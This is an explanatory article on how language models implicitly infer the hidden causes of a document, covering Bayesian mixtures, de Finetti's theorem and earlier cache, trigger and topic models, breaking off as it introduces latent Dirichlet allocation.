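# How Language Models Infer the Hidden Causes of a Document

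## Next-word prediction and the hidden causes of a document

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn to do this from an enormous collection of documents, such as news reports, recipes, court filings, computer code and arguments on web forums. Each document's author, subject and purpose shaped its words, but the collection has no labels for them.

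A document's hidden causes matter for predicting its next word. After "Add the", a recipe will probably continue with an ingredient and an arithmetic lesson with a number. A program that predicts both documents well must in some way respond to evidence in the text so far about which kind of document it is. According to several theories of language models, the ideal response is the one given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and training pushes a model towards that response.

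### Tokens and the training loss

Models work on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of text pieces. The notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, show a vocabulary in which "undoubtedly" is a single token while the drawn-out "beeaaaach" breaks into several. In extreme cases, the software splits a word into characters or bytes. Vocabularies typically hold 30,000 to 100,000 tokens (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026, *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*). The theory is the same for words and tokens.

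Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

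Training needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position. The cross-entropy loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word is "all", the toy model's loss is −log₂ 0.44, or 1.18 bits; if it is "that", the loss is 3.64 bits. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss. The loss in bits is also a code length, because an optimal code uses −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss summed over a sequence equals the length of a compressed version of it, in which a predictor that has seen only the earlier items encodes each new one.

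Jurafsky and Martin call this stage pretraining. Chatbot developers then add instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests with good responses, and alignment, which rewards the model for responses that people prefer. The argument that follows is about pretraining, because alignment gives the model an objective besides predicting found text.

### Why the true distribution has the lowest loss

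Fix one particular past, and suppose that texts with this past continue with token *w* with probability *p(w)*. A model that outputs *q(w)* instead has an expected loss of

$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) \;=\; -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w) \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The left-hand side is the cross-entropy. The first sum on the right is the entropy of *p*, the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q*, and it is the only part that depends on the model.

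The divergence is never negative, a result called Gibbs' inequality. The proof uses the fact that ln *z* ≤ *z* − 1 for any positive number *z*, with equality only at *z* = 1. Substituting *z* = *q(w)*/*p(w)*, multiplying by *p(w)* and summing over the tokens that can occur shows that minus the divergence is at most Σ*q(w)* − Σ*p(w)*. This difference is at most zero, and the divergence is zero only if *q* = *p*. So the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the true conditional distribution.

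Kong and colleagues remark that "Yesterday, the weather was" could continue with "nice" or "bad". Suppose "nice" follows 70% of the time and "bad" 30%. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average log loss of 0.88 bits. The loss is 1.00 bits if the model assigns 50% to each word, and 1.10 bits if it assigns 90% to "nice" and 10% to "bad", so overconfidence in the likelier word is worse here than treating both words as equally likely.

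The same reasoning applies to whole documents, since a document's loss is the sum of the losses at its positions. But a prefix that never occurs in the training distribution contributes nothing to the expected loss, so two optimal predictors can disagree completely about how to continue it.

### A document and its source

Hidden causes come in only with an assumption about where documents come from. Kong and colleagues give the example of a story in which the narrator goes to a bar, meets old friends and orders a… The next word is likely to be "beer" or "cocktail", but a reader who saw only the last few words might just as well expect a three-course menu. We can describe this text as having a long memory, meaning that the word "bar" still affects which words are likely many words later. Or we can suppose that the document has an unstated context, "friends in a bar", which affects which words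 are likely throughout.

The second description has two steps. The first draws a value *D* from a distribution *p(D)*, called the prior, and the second draws the whole text from *p(text | D)*. *D* is a latent variable because it shapes the text but nobody observes it, and it is a document-level latent because it stays the same from the first word to the last. It may stand for a topic, a task, an author, or all of these together. The process that produces text for a given *D* is called a source. In the version that Kong and colleagues analyse, all sources share one component for short-range grammar, which makes "cat" an unlikely word after "the weather was" whatever the context, and each document draws a second component of its own.

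What should a predictor output if it sees the text but not *D*? By the ordinary rules of probability, one adds up the joint probability of the next token and *D* over all values of *D*, and then splits each term in two:

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{past})=\sum_D p(\text{next}, D\mid\text{past})=\sum_D p(\text{next}\mid\text{past},D)\;p(D\mid\text{past}).$$

This is the mixture equation. Each source makes its own prediction, and the weights *p(D | past)* say how much each one counts. These weights are the posterior: the probabilities of the latent's possible values, given the text read so far. Bayes' rule supplies them,

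$$p(D\mid\text{past})=\frac{p(\text{past}\mid D)\,p(D)}{p(\text{past})},$$

where *p(past | D)*, the likelihood, is the probability that source *D* would have produced this text. The weighted average as a whole is the posterior predictive. For a latent with a continuous range of values, an integral replaces the sum.

The weights can be updated with each new token instead of being recalculated from scratch. Each source's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability the source assigned to the token, then divided by the probability the whole mixture assigned to it. A source gains weight if it assigned the token a higher probability than the mixture did.

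Together, the mixture equation and the result about loss imply that if documents come from such a recipe, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the posterior predictive, even though *D* does not appear explicitly in the data or the training procedure. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an early general account of this for networks that train on many tasks. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) explains that a training set made by drawing a task and then data from the task is implicitly a sample from a Bayesian mixture, and that the mixture itself is the unique best predictor of that data.

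### Two authors

Suppose a document comes from one of two authors, each with prior probability 0.5. At every position, the first author uses the word "whilst" with probability 0.02 and the second with probability 0.005, regardless of what came before. For the first word, the mixture of the two authors' distributions gives "whilst" a probability of 0.0125, the average of the two probabilities.

The first word turns out to be "whilst". The weight of the first author becomes 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.0125 = 0.80. The prediction for the next position is then

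$$0.80\times 0.02+0.20\times 0.005=0.017.$$

If "whilst" appears again, the weight on the first author rises to 0.80 × 0.02 / 0.017, or about 0.94. Every other word is much weaker evidence against the first author. Each one multiplies the odds on that author by 0.98/0.995, so it takes about 91 of them to cancel a single "whilst". The order of the words does not affect the result, a property statisticians call exchangeability.

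The figure 0.017 is neither author's own probability but an average of the two, weighted by how likely each author is. A program that picked the likelier author and output 0.02 would do slightly worse on average, by about 0.0003 bits at that position. The program also can't output the same number every time, because the right number depends on the earlier text. Genewein and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that a predictor without memory of the sequence cannot, in general, match this weighted average, however flexible it is otherwise.

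A predictor that had been told the author's name could do better than 0.017. Papers differ on whether they compare the model with an informed predictor like this or with the best predictor that does not know *D*. In *Generalization Bounds*, Kong and colleagues use a predictor that knows the document's context. One term in their bound on the excess loss falls only as documents get longer, because the model has to infer the context from the document's own words. The excess loss can in principle reach zero when the comparison is with the best predictor that does not know *D*.

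### Causes that change along the way

Unlike a document's author, some hidden quantities change as the text goes on, such as the position in a chess game that a commentator is describing. A latent of this kind is an evolving state, and the simplest model with one is the hidden Markov model. It has hidden states, a probability of starting in each, a table of transition probabilities from each state to the next, and a table of emission probabilities for what each state produces. Under the model's two assumptions, the next state depends only on the current one, and each observation depends only on the state that produced it.

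Jurafsky and Martin explain it with a diary that records how many ice creams a man ate each day. A later climatologist uses the diary to try to infer whether each day was hot or cold. In their example, the first day is hot with probability 0.8, and three ice creams are four times as likely on a hot day as on a cold one. An entry of "3" therefore raises the probability that the first day was hot from 0.80 to 0.94, the same increase that a second "whilst" produced for the first author. A hot day follows a hot one with probability 0.6 and a cold one with probability 0.5, so the probability that the second day is hot is only about 0.59. Evidence about a hidden state becomes less informative over time if the state can change, as the weather does, but it accumulates if the state is fixed, as the author of a document is.

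A single model can easily combine the two kinds of latent. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which a "concept" is sampled for each document and sets the transition table of a hidden Markov model, which then generates the tokens. The paper uses this setup to explain in-context learning, where a language model gets better at a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

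### Data, ideal predictor and network

Papers on this topic often conflate three claims. The first is that the data can be described as a mixture of sources. The second is that an ideal predictor's output equals the posterior predictive distribution. The third is that a trained network contains some computation that weighs the possible sources and averages over them. The third claim does not follow from the other two.

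The claim that the data is a mixture is trivial by itself, because any distribution over documents is a mixture if each document counts as its own source, or if a single source can have a long memory. Different sets of components can also produce identical probabilities, as Kong and colleagues note of their own model, so the text doesn't determine which mixture is right. The more interesting question is whether a mixture of fairly few, fairly simple sources describes real text well.

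The claim about the ideal predictor is a theorem once we specify how the data are generated. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give two conditions for it to apply to a real network's outputs. Some setting of the weights must be able to express the Bayesian predictor, and training must converge to that setting. They note that the largest models may fail to match this predictor because of limited capacity, limited data, imperfect optimisation or unfamiliar inputs, though they expect the match to get closer as models improve. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the training distribution exactly, so their theorem describes that distribution and applies to a network only to the extent that the network matches it.

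Even a perfect match between a model's predictions and the Bayesian ones would not show how the model computes them. In the two-author example, the right prediction depends on just two numbers, the length of the text and the count of "whilst". A lookup table with an entry for every pair would give the same 0.017 as the mixture equation without ever comparing the two authors. This is why the usual term is implicit Bayesian inference, which means predicting as if by the posterior predictive, without an explicit step that computes a posterior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the same idea as amortized inference. The work of inference is done once, in pretraining, and afterwards the network approximates the map from prompt to prediction that Bayes' rule would define, without running the rule.

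Some papers separate claims about a model's outputs from claims about its internal workings. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) treats a model's next-token probabilities as a posterior predictive over themes but expressly declines to assume that the model represents any theme. Others are less cautious. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a trained transformer, the network design behind most current language models, gave estimates very close to those of the exact Bayesian procedure, and concludes that the transformer performs approximate Bayesian inference. That is a fair description of the transformer's outputs, but the comparison gives no information about how it computes them.

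Researchers often examine a network's internal activations with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from them. A successful probe is not conclusive. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats probes that recover the next token as evidence for a hypothesis about latents, not as proof that the hypothesis holds for the trained network. Interventions can provide further evidence. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) first showed that small transformers tracked exact posteriors to within a fraction of a bit on two artificial tasks, then disabled components one at a time to study the mechanism. One component in the first layer mattered far more than the rest, and many later ones were partly redundant. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined the arithmetic in more detail and found activations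 that encode a belief about the hidden cause, which a later normalising step converts into an approximate posterior. These results come from small networks on problems where researchers can compute the correct posterior and check against it, which nobody can do for web text.

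## Exchangeable sequences and de Finetti's theorem

The two-author example started with a hidden author and led to predictions that don't depend on word order. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti instead assumed only that order makes no difference to the probabilities, and proved that they must then have the form of an average over a hidden variable. He presented the work at a congress in Bologna in 1928, and Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated the paper into English in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*. For data that meet its conditions, the theorem justifies talking about latents without assuming them at the outset.

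### Exchangeable but not independent

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. If coin tosses are exchangeable, HHHT, HHTH, HTHH and THHH all have the same probability, but HHTT may have a different one because it has fewer heads.

Independent tosses of a coin with a known bias are exchangeable, but so are many sequences whose items are not independent. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability *p*, and every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The first toss is heads with probability 1/2. The probability of two heads in a row is the average of *p*², which is 1/3, whereas independence would give 1/4. After one head, the probability of another is therefore 2/3. The first toss changes this probability only because it is evidence about *p*, and for someone who already knew *p* the tosses would be independent.

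In *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out that a forecaster who assumes independence can't learn anything, because the prediction for the next item ignores the past. They also stress that exchangeability is a judgement about information, not about a physical mechanism. Their example is an urn of white and black balls in a fixed but unknown ratio. Nobody chose the ratio at random, but a person who thinks the order of the draws is uninformative will assign the same probabilities as if somebody had.

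### The theorem and why it holds

Let *X*₁, *X*₂, … be an infinite sequence of heads and tails, and suppose that every finite stretch of it is exchangeable. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that any particular string of *n* tosses with *h* heads has probability

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 p^{\,h}(1-p)^{\,n-h}\,d\mu(p).$$

The sequence is a mixture of independent coin tosses, and μ is the prior over the coin's bias. Conversely, any such mixture is exchangeable, because the right-hand side depends on the number of heads and not on their positions. Hewitt and Savage later extended the theorem well beyond two outcomes, as Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) recount in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*. For tokens, the mixture is over probability distributions on the whole vocabulary.

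The theorem has a fairly intuitive explanation. If we know that 700 of the first 1,000 tosses were heads, but not which ones, exchangeability makes every arrangement equally likely. The first few tosses are then like draws without replacement from an urn with 700 balls marked "heads" and 300 marked "tails". The first two are both heads with probability 0.4898, compared with 0.49 for two independent tosses of a coin with bias 0.7. Since we don't know the number of heads, we average over the possible numbers, and the result is very nearly a mixture of independent coins. The error disappears as the number of tosses grows from 1,000 to infinity.

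The remaining step is to show that the proportion of heads has a limiting distribution. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, proves this by showing that the average of the proportion's *k*-th power approaches the probability that the first *k* tosses are all heads. These limits determine a single distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, which is μ. The probabilities of observable events therefore fully determine the prior over the hidden bias.

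### Three heads, one tail and an urn

Take the uniform prior again and suppose the first four tosses give three heads and one tail. Bayes' rule gives a posterior density proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*), and the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^4(1-p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)\,dp}=\frac{1/30}{1/20}=\frac{4}{6}.$$

This is an instance of the Beta-Bernoulli rule. If the prior is a Beta distribution, with density proportional to *p*^(*a*−1)(1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), then after *h* heads in *n* tosses the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is (*a* + *h*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The prior has the same effect as *a* heads and *b* tails seen in advance. The uniform prior has *a* = *b* = 1, so it pulls the prediction from the observed frequency of 3/4 towards 1/2.

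A Pólya urn gives the same probabilities without an unknown bias. The urn starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". We draw a ball at random, put it back, add another with the same mark, and repeat. After three heads and one tail, four of the six balls are marked "heads", so the probability that the next draw is heads is 4/6. The probability of HHHT is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20, and the probability of THHH is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, also 1/20. Reordering the draws rearranges the numerators but doesn't change the product.

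Every sequence of outcomes has the same probability under this urn as under a coin with a uniformly random bias, so no one could tell the two apart from a record of outcomes, however long. But the urn contains nothing hidden, since anyone can look inside and count the balls. The proportion of heads balls settles to a limit that varies from one run to the next, but the draws produce that limit, while the coin's bias is fixed before the first toss.

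### What a predictor has to remember

The urn keeps no record of the order of the draws, and doesn't need one. A summary *s* of the past is a predictive sufficient statistic if it predicts the next item as well as the whole past does:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_{n+1}\mid s(x_1,\dots,x_n)).$$

For the coin, the counts of heads and tails are such a summary. Their ratio alone isn't enough, because the prediction also depends on the number of tosses. After three heads and one tail, the predicted probability of heads is 0.67. After thirty heads and ten tails, the ratio is the same but the probability is 31/42, or 0.74, because forty tosses outweigh the prior more than four do.

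*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) applies the idea to language models. A model computes its next-token probabilities from an internal list of numbers, the embedding, so if the probabilities are perfect, the embedding must be a predictive sufficient statistic. The posterior over sources is also one if the items are independent given the source. For a hidden Markov model, the posterior over the next hidden state is sufficient. But other statistics can be sufficient too, such as the counts in the urn example.

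A sequence may not be exchangeable even if each prediction depends only on the counts so far. Suppose the chance of drawing each outcome from the urn is instead proportional to the square of its number of balls. The predictions still don't depend on order, but HHT now has probability 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 = 0.04, while HTH has probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.05. Fortini and Petrone show that the next two items must also be equally likely in either order, whatever came before. A test that shuffles a prompt and checks only that the next prediction stays the same would not detect a violation of this second condition.

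### Implicit inference in sequence models

If we condition both sides of de Finetti's formula on the items seen so far, we get a prediction rule, the posterior predictive distribution from the mixture equation. Korshunova, Degrave and colleagues (2018) concluded in *BRUNO* that learning to fit an exchangeable model to sequences is implicitly learning to reason about the hidden variables behind them. They trained a network on sequences of 20 images. Each sequence came from one class, such as a single handwritten character, so the network had to infer the class to predict the next image. It converted each image into numerical features and applied an exchangeable prediction formula to them, without computing a posterior over classes. Given a few examples of a character from outside its training set, it could generate more without retraining.

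Korshunova (2018), in *BRUNO*, a blog post on the same work, adds that every exchangeable predictor corresponds to some Bayesian model, though we may not know which one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, state that a predictor's outputs match those of a Bayesian model with independent draws from an unknown source if and only if those outputs define an exchangeable sequence. They credit the phrase "implicit Bayesian inference" to a 2022 piece by Ferenc Huszár, one of BRUNO's designers, who used it to describe this link.

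The equivalence is about the predictor's own probabilities, which in BRUNO are exchangeable by construction. An ordinary network has to learn exchangeability from exchangeable data, and general-purpose language models train mostly on ordinary text. They may still come close on simple problems. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models shown biased coin flips broadly followed Bayesian updates, and that their errors came mainly from poorly calibrated priors. Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property, a consequence of exchangeability, and reported violations.

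Predictions also depend on which sources the prior covers. *A Research Question*, an undated online note, describes a hypothetical network trained on sequences in which one symbol has frequency either 1/3 or 2/3, and then tested on a sequence where the frequency is 1/2. Under Bayes' rule, each appearance of the symbol doubles the odds on the 2/3 source and each absence halves them. If the symbol appears 55 times in 100, the odds reach 1,024 to 1 and the prediction is almost exactly 2/3. A uniform prior over all frequencies would give 0.55. Exact inference does worse here than a constant guess of 1/2, with a loss of 1.08 bits per symbol against 1.00. It is hard to say what a real network would do, because the training loss hardly constrains predictions on sequences this rare.

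Huszár has since co-written *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025). It argues that implicit Bayesian inference does not adequately explain how models behave on compositional tasks, which combine simpler ones.

### Whether the latent is real

For an infinite exchangeable sequence the distribution μ is unique, which only partly answers the worry that different mixtures can produce the same text. The theorem recovers a distribution over frequencies, so two authors with the same word frequencies would count as a single value of the latent. The Pólya urn also has a latent in the theorem's sense, although it has no hidden bias.

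Fortini and Petrone treat the latent as the limit of the observed frequencies, and warn that the usual wording can misleadingly suggest a true value behind the data. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) applies de Finetti's view to sequence models, treating uncertainty about a latent concept as uncertainty about unseen data. On this reading, being unsure of a coin's bias after four tosses is the same as being unsure what proportion of heads a very long run would contain.

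De Finetti went further and suggested that chance itself is objectified credence, roughly degrees of belief that people treat as a feature of the world. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* that this seems to require rational beliefs to have symmetries they should not have. Understanding language models does not require settling that dispute. Exchangeable predictions are compatible with a real author or topic behind the text, but equally with stable word frequencies alone, so choosing between these explanations requires other evidence.

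### Sequences that end

The exact theorem needs a sequence that could continue forever, but documents are finite. Gavalakis and colleagues repeat a counterexample by the statistician Persi Diaconis. Suppose two tosses always give exactly one head, with HT and TH equally likely. The pair is exchangeable, but no mixture of coins can produce it, because never producing HH requires the probability of heads to be 0 with certainty, while never producing TT requires it to be 1.

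The first head rules out a second, which cannot happen in a mixture of independent draws. In such a mixture, seeing an item can raise the probability of seeing it again or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and David Freedman showed that the distribution of the first *k* items of an exchangeable sequence of length *n* is within *k*(*k* − 1)/*n* of some mixture of independent draws, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. If each item has only *c* possible values, the distance is also at most 2*ck*/*n*. For ten tosses out of 10,000, the second bound is 0.004. For ten words from an exchangeable text of 1,000 words, the first bound is 0.09, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 the second is 1,000, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 2. Neither bound guarantees anything about all 1,000 words together.

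### Where order matters

Ordinary text is not exchangeable. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but have very different probabilities, and most other orderings of those words are ungrammatical. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) acknowledges this for syntax but uses exchangeability as an approximation for topic, as does latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model of topics that ignores word order. The approximation is reasonable because a shuffled article about volcanoes still contains words like "lava" and "magma", which indicate its topic.

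Partial exchangeability is a weaker condition that requires the probability to stay the same only under certain reorderings. One version allows reorderings that keep the first item and the number of transitions of each kind. The strings *aabba* and *abbaa* then have equal probability, since both start with *a* and contain the transitions *aa*, *ab*, *bb* and *ba* once each. The string *ababa* has the same letters but may have a different probability. Diaconis and Freedman showed that if an infinite sequence of this type keeps returning to its first item, it is a mixture of Markov chains, in which each item depends only on the one before. The predictive sufficient statistic is then the transition counts and the current item, instead of simple counts. The online notebook *Exchangeable Random Sequences* places de Finetti's theorem in a family of results that split stationary processes, whose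 statistics do not change over time, into ergodic components.

A shopping list is roughly exchangeable. People may group items by aisle or by dish, but reordering the list usually changes little. A mixture of i.i.d. draws still models it poorly, because someone who has written "milk" is unlikely to write it again, and such a mixture can't make an item less likely once it has appeared. A better model first chooses a set of items, perhaps for a planned curry, and then lists them in random order. The planned curry is a valid document-level latent, even though the items are not independent given it.

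The sentences of an encyclopedia entry are harder to treat as exchangeable. The first sentence usually defines the subject, so we might keep it in place and reorder only the rest. Even then, reordering can separate a "she" from the name it refers to, and in a biography a sentence about 1891 is more likely to be followed by one about 1892 than by one about 1870. Ignoring the order makes a guess about the entry's subject only slightly worse, but it makes a prediction of the next sentence considerably worse.

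In a proof, "so *n* = 2*k*" has to come after "let *n* be even". A writer can swap two independent lemmas, but whether a swap is harmless depends on what the steps contain, so no fixed rule about positions can identify the harmless swaps. What the proof has established so far is an evolving state. The branch of mathematics and the author's notation are document-level latents, and the mixture equation still applies to them, because it allows each source to produce text in which order matters. But de Finetti's theorem gives no reason to expect those sources to be simple.

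## Topic models and cache models before the transformer

Engineers built document-level latents into language models by hand for about three decades before large transformers replaced those models. Most of them worked on speech recognition, where sound alone often leaves several candidate words. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (Ueberla, 1994) gives the example of a recogniser that can't tell "peach" from "teach". A language model can choose between them by giving "peach" a much higher probability after "He ate the".

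### N-grams and their short memory

An n-gram model predicts each word from the *n* − 1 words before it. The trigram, long the standard choice, uses two, and in its simplest form it estimates the probability of *w* after *u v* as

$$P(w\mid u,v)=\frac{C(u\,v\,w)}{C(u\,v)},$$

where *C* is the number of times a string occurs in the training text. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, points out that if "party on" occurs 20 times and "party on Tuesday" never does, this formula gives "Tuesday" a probability of zero. Smoothing methods correct this by moving some probability to unseen combinations, usually with the help of predictions from shorter contexts.

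With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a trigram model has 10¹² probabilities to estimate, and each extra word of context multiplies that number by 10,000. Goodman tried n-grams of up to 20 words and found that performance levelled off at five to seven. A trigram model uses only the previous two words, so it gives the same prediction after "Add the" whether the 300 words before that were a recipe or an arithmetic lesson.

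*A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling* (Rosenfeld, 1996) describes a test of how much information earlier words carry about the next one. Each model predicted a word from the single word *d* places back, using the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English. The results are in perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits, so a model that always chose evenly among 100 words would have a perplexity of 100. Perplexity was 83 when *d* was 1, 119 when it was 2, about 139 for every distance from 5 to 10, and 141 at a distance of 1,000, which served as a control. The gap between 139 and 141 is about 0.02 bits, but a document has hundreds of earlier words, and Rosenfeld concluded that the distant past contains information spread thinly across all of it. In a separate experiment at IBM, people who could see the whole document competed with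 a trigram model to predict the next word. In 40% of the cases where the people did better, the next word or a related one had already appeared.

### Caches

Roland Kuhn, a student at McGill University, proposed a simple remedy in 1988. A cache model keeps a list of recent words and gives them extra probability:

$$P(w\mid\text{past})=\lambda\,P_{\text{n-gram}}(w\mid\text{last few words})+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{c(w)}{n}.$$

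Here *c(w)* is the number of times *w* occurs among the *n* words in the cache, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that engineers tune on separate text. The term "cache" comes from the fast memory where a computer keeps recently used data.

Kuhn (1988), in *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition*, illustrates the need for it with the words "the old", after which "man" is usually much likelier than "band". If the last few sentences mentioned a band several times and no man, a human listener would expect "band". Kuhn's model first predicts a part of speech and then a word within it, with a separate 200-word cache for each of 19 parts of speech. For singular nouns, the fitted weights were about 0.60 on the noun's general frequency and 0.40 on the cache. Suppose "man" makes up 1% of singular nouns in the training text and "band" 0.1%, and "band" accounts for 10 of the last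 200 singular nouns while "man" accounts for none. Given that the next word is a singular noun, its probabilities are

$$P(\text{band})=0.60\times0.001+0.40\times0.05=0.0206,\qquad P(\text{man})=0.60\times0.01=0.006.$$

"Man" was ten times as likely as "band" without the cache, and "band" is now more than three times as likely as "man".

Kuhn expected caches to help mainly with content words such as nouns, which come in bursts. But the fitted cache weights were higher for function words, at 0.92 for prepositions. He thought this was because English has few prepositions, so a cache of 200 occurrences gives a good estimate of how often each is currently in use, whereas many nouns are missing from their cache. If that is right, a cache responds to a writer's style as well as to the topic, as the count of "whilst" did in the two-author example.

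Kuhn's results call for caution. On varied British texts from the LOB corpus, the cache cut perplexity from 332 to 107, a far larger gain than later work found. Ueberla's survey gives reductions of 8% to 23% for a later cache model and about the same for others. Kuhn's training text had only about 390,000 words, and the test grouped samples of the same genre together, which helps a cache that carries over from one sample to the next. An earlier paper by Kuhn, *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, reports that a cache multiplied the average probability of prepositions by as much as 7.5, which is hard to believe because words like "of" and "in" are spread so evenly through text. Kuhn and de Mori's journal version, *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition* (1990), made the idea widely known, and they published corrections to the paper in 1992.

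A cache can also make one speech recognition error lead to another, because the recogniser fills it with its own output. In Goodman's example, a system that mishears "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" may later turn "speech recognition" into "beach wreck ignition".

### Triggers

A cache can raise the probability only of words that have already appeared. Rosenfeld instead used trigger pairs, in which one word anywhere earlier in the document changes the probability of another. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the best triggers for "harvest" included "crop", "corn", "soybean" and "drought". Rosenfeld started from 400 million possible pairs and ranked them by mutual information, the average number of bits that one word's presence provides about the other's. For 68% of words, the best trigger was the word itself, so a cache already captures much of the strongest evidence.

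Rosenfeld combined triggers with n-grams by the principle of maximum entropy. The method requires the model to match chosen averages in the training text, such as how often "bank" appears somewhere after "loan", and otherwise makes the distribution as even as possible. The model multiplies a word's score by a fitted factor for each trigger that has occurred, then rescales the scores to sum to 1. Evidence therefore combines by multiplication, as in Bayes' rule. Maximum entropy reduced perplexity by 23%, compared with 10% for an earlier system that averaged the predictions of triggers and n-grams, although Rosenfeld notes that the comparison was not fully controlled.

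Increasing the number of triggers per word from three to six added only two percentage points. According to Rosenfeld, this is probably because many triggers for the same word overlap. "Corn" and "soybean" both suggest an article about farming, so once one has appeared, the other adds less information. A model with an explicit variable for the topic can account for this overlap directly.

### Mixtures of topics

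Rukmini Iyer and Mari Ostendorf put a hidden variable into the n-gram model itself. They grouped training sentences into several types and fitted an n-gram model to each. In business news, Goodman suggests, the types might be market reports full of numbers, company news about mergers and promotions, and general stories. The probability of a sentence is then

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\sum_j \sigma_j\prod_{i=1}^N P(w_i\mid w_{i-2},w_{i-1},s_j),$$

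where σ*ⱼ* is the prior probability of type *sⱼ*. Dividing this probability for the words up to position *i* by the probability for the words up to *i* − 1 gives the mixture equation, with weights that follow Bayes' rule. The latent lasts for only one sentence, though, so the model starts again from the prior at each full stop.

In *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache*, Clarkson and Robinson divided the training text by topic, built a language model for each part, and combined the models using weights adjusted to suit the text being recognized. The weights describe a blend of topics, so the combined model can represent a document that is partly about sport and partly about money.

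Other models of the late 1990s learned their topics from data. Jerome Bellegarda used latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of how often each word occurs in each document, so that every word and document becomes a short list of numbers. His model gives more probability to words whose numbers are close to those of the text so far, and uses an n-gram model to account for local word order. Daniel Gildea and Thomas Hofmann used a probabilistic version in which each topic is a distribution over words. Their model repeatedly adjusts the topic proportions to fit the text so far, averages the topics' predictions in those proportions, and combines the result with a trigram model. It uses a single best estimate of the proportions, whereas a fully Bayesian predictor would average over all the proportions that the text leaves possible.

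The gains varied with the component and the amount of training text:

| Added component | Source | Text | Baseline | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | Goodman | Business news, 100,000 training words | Smoothed trigram | Up to 34% (0.6 bits) |
| Cache | Goodman | Business news, 284 million training words | Smoothed trigram | Up to 15% (0.23 bits) |
| Cache with decay | Clarkson and Robinson | Text from several domains | Trigram | 14% |
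| Three triggers per word | Rosenfeld | *Wall Street Journal*, 5 million training words | Trigram | 23% (173 to 134) |
| Topic mixture | Clarkson and Robinson | Text from several domains | Trigram | 24% |
| Sentence types | Goodman | Business news, 284 million training words | Same n-gram without types | Nearly 19% (0.3 bits) |

The percentages are not directly comparable across papers because the texts and baselines differ. Within Goodman's experiments, more training text made the cache less useful and sentence types more useful. The gain from sentence types rose from about 0.1 bits at 100,000 words to nearly 0.3 at 284 million. More text makes it possible to fit more types, and Goodman found improvements up to at least 64 types. Iyer and Ostendorf had reported a 19% reduction with only five types, about twice what Goodman got on similar data by grouping sentences in a simpler way.

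### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, gave topic blends a complete probabilistic recipe. It relies on the Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of proportions that sum to 1 and extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The recipe, as *Deep de Finetti* sets it out, is:

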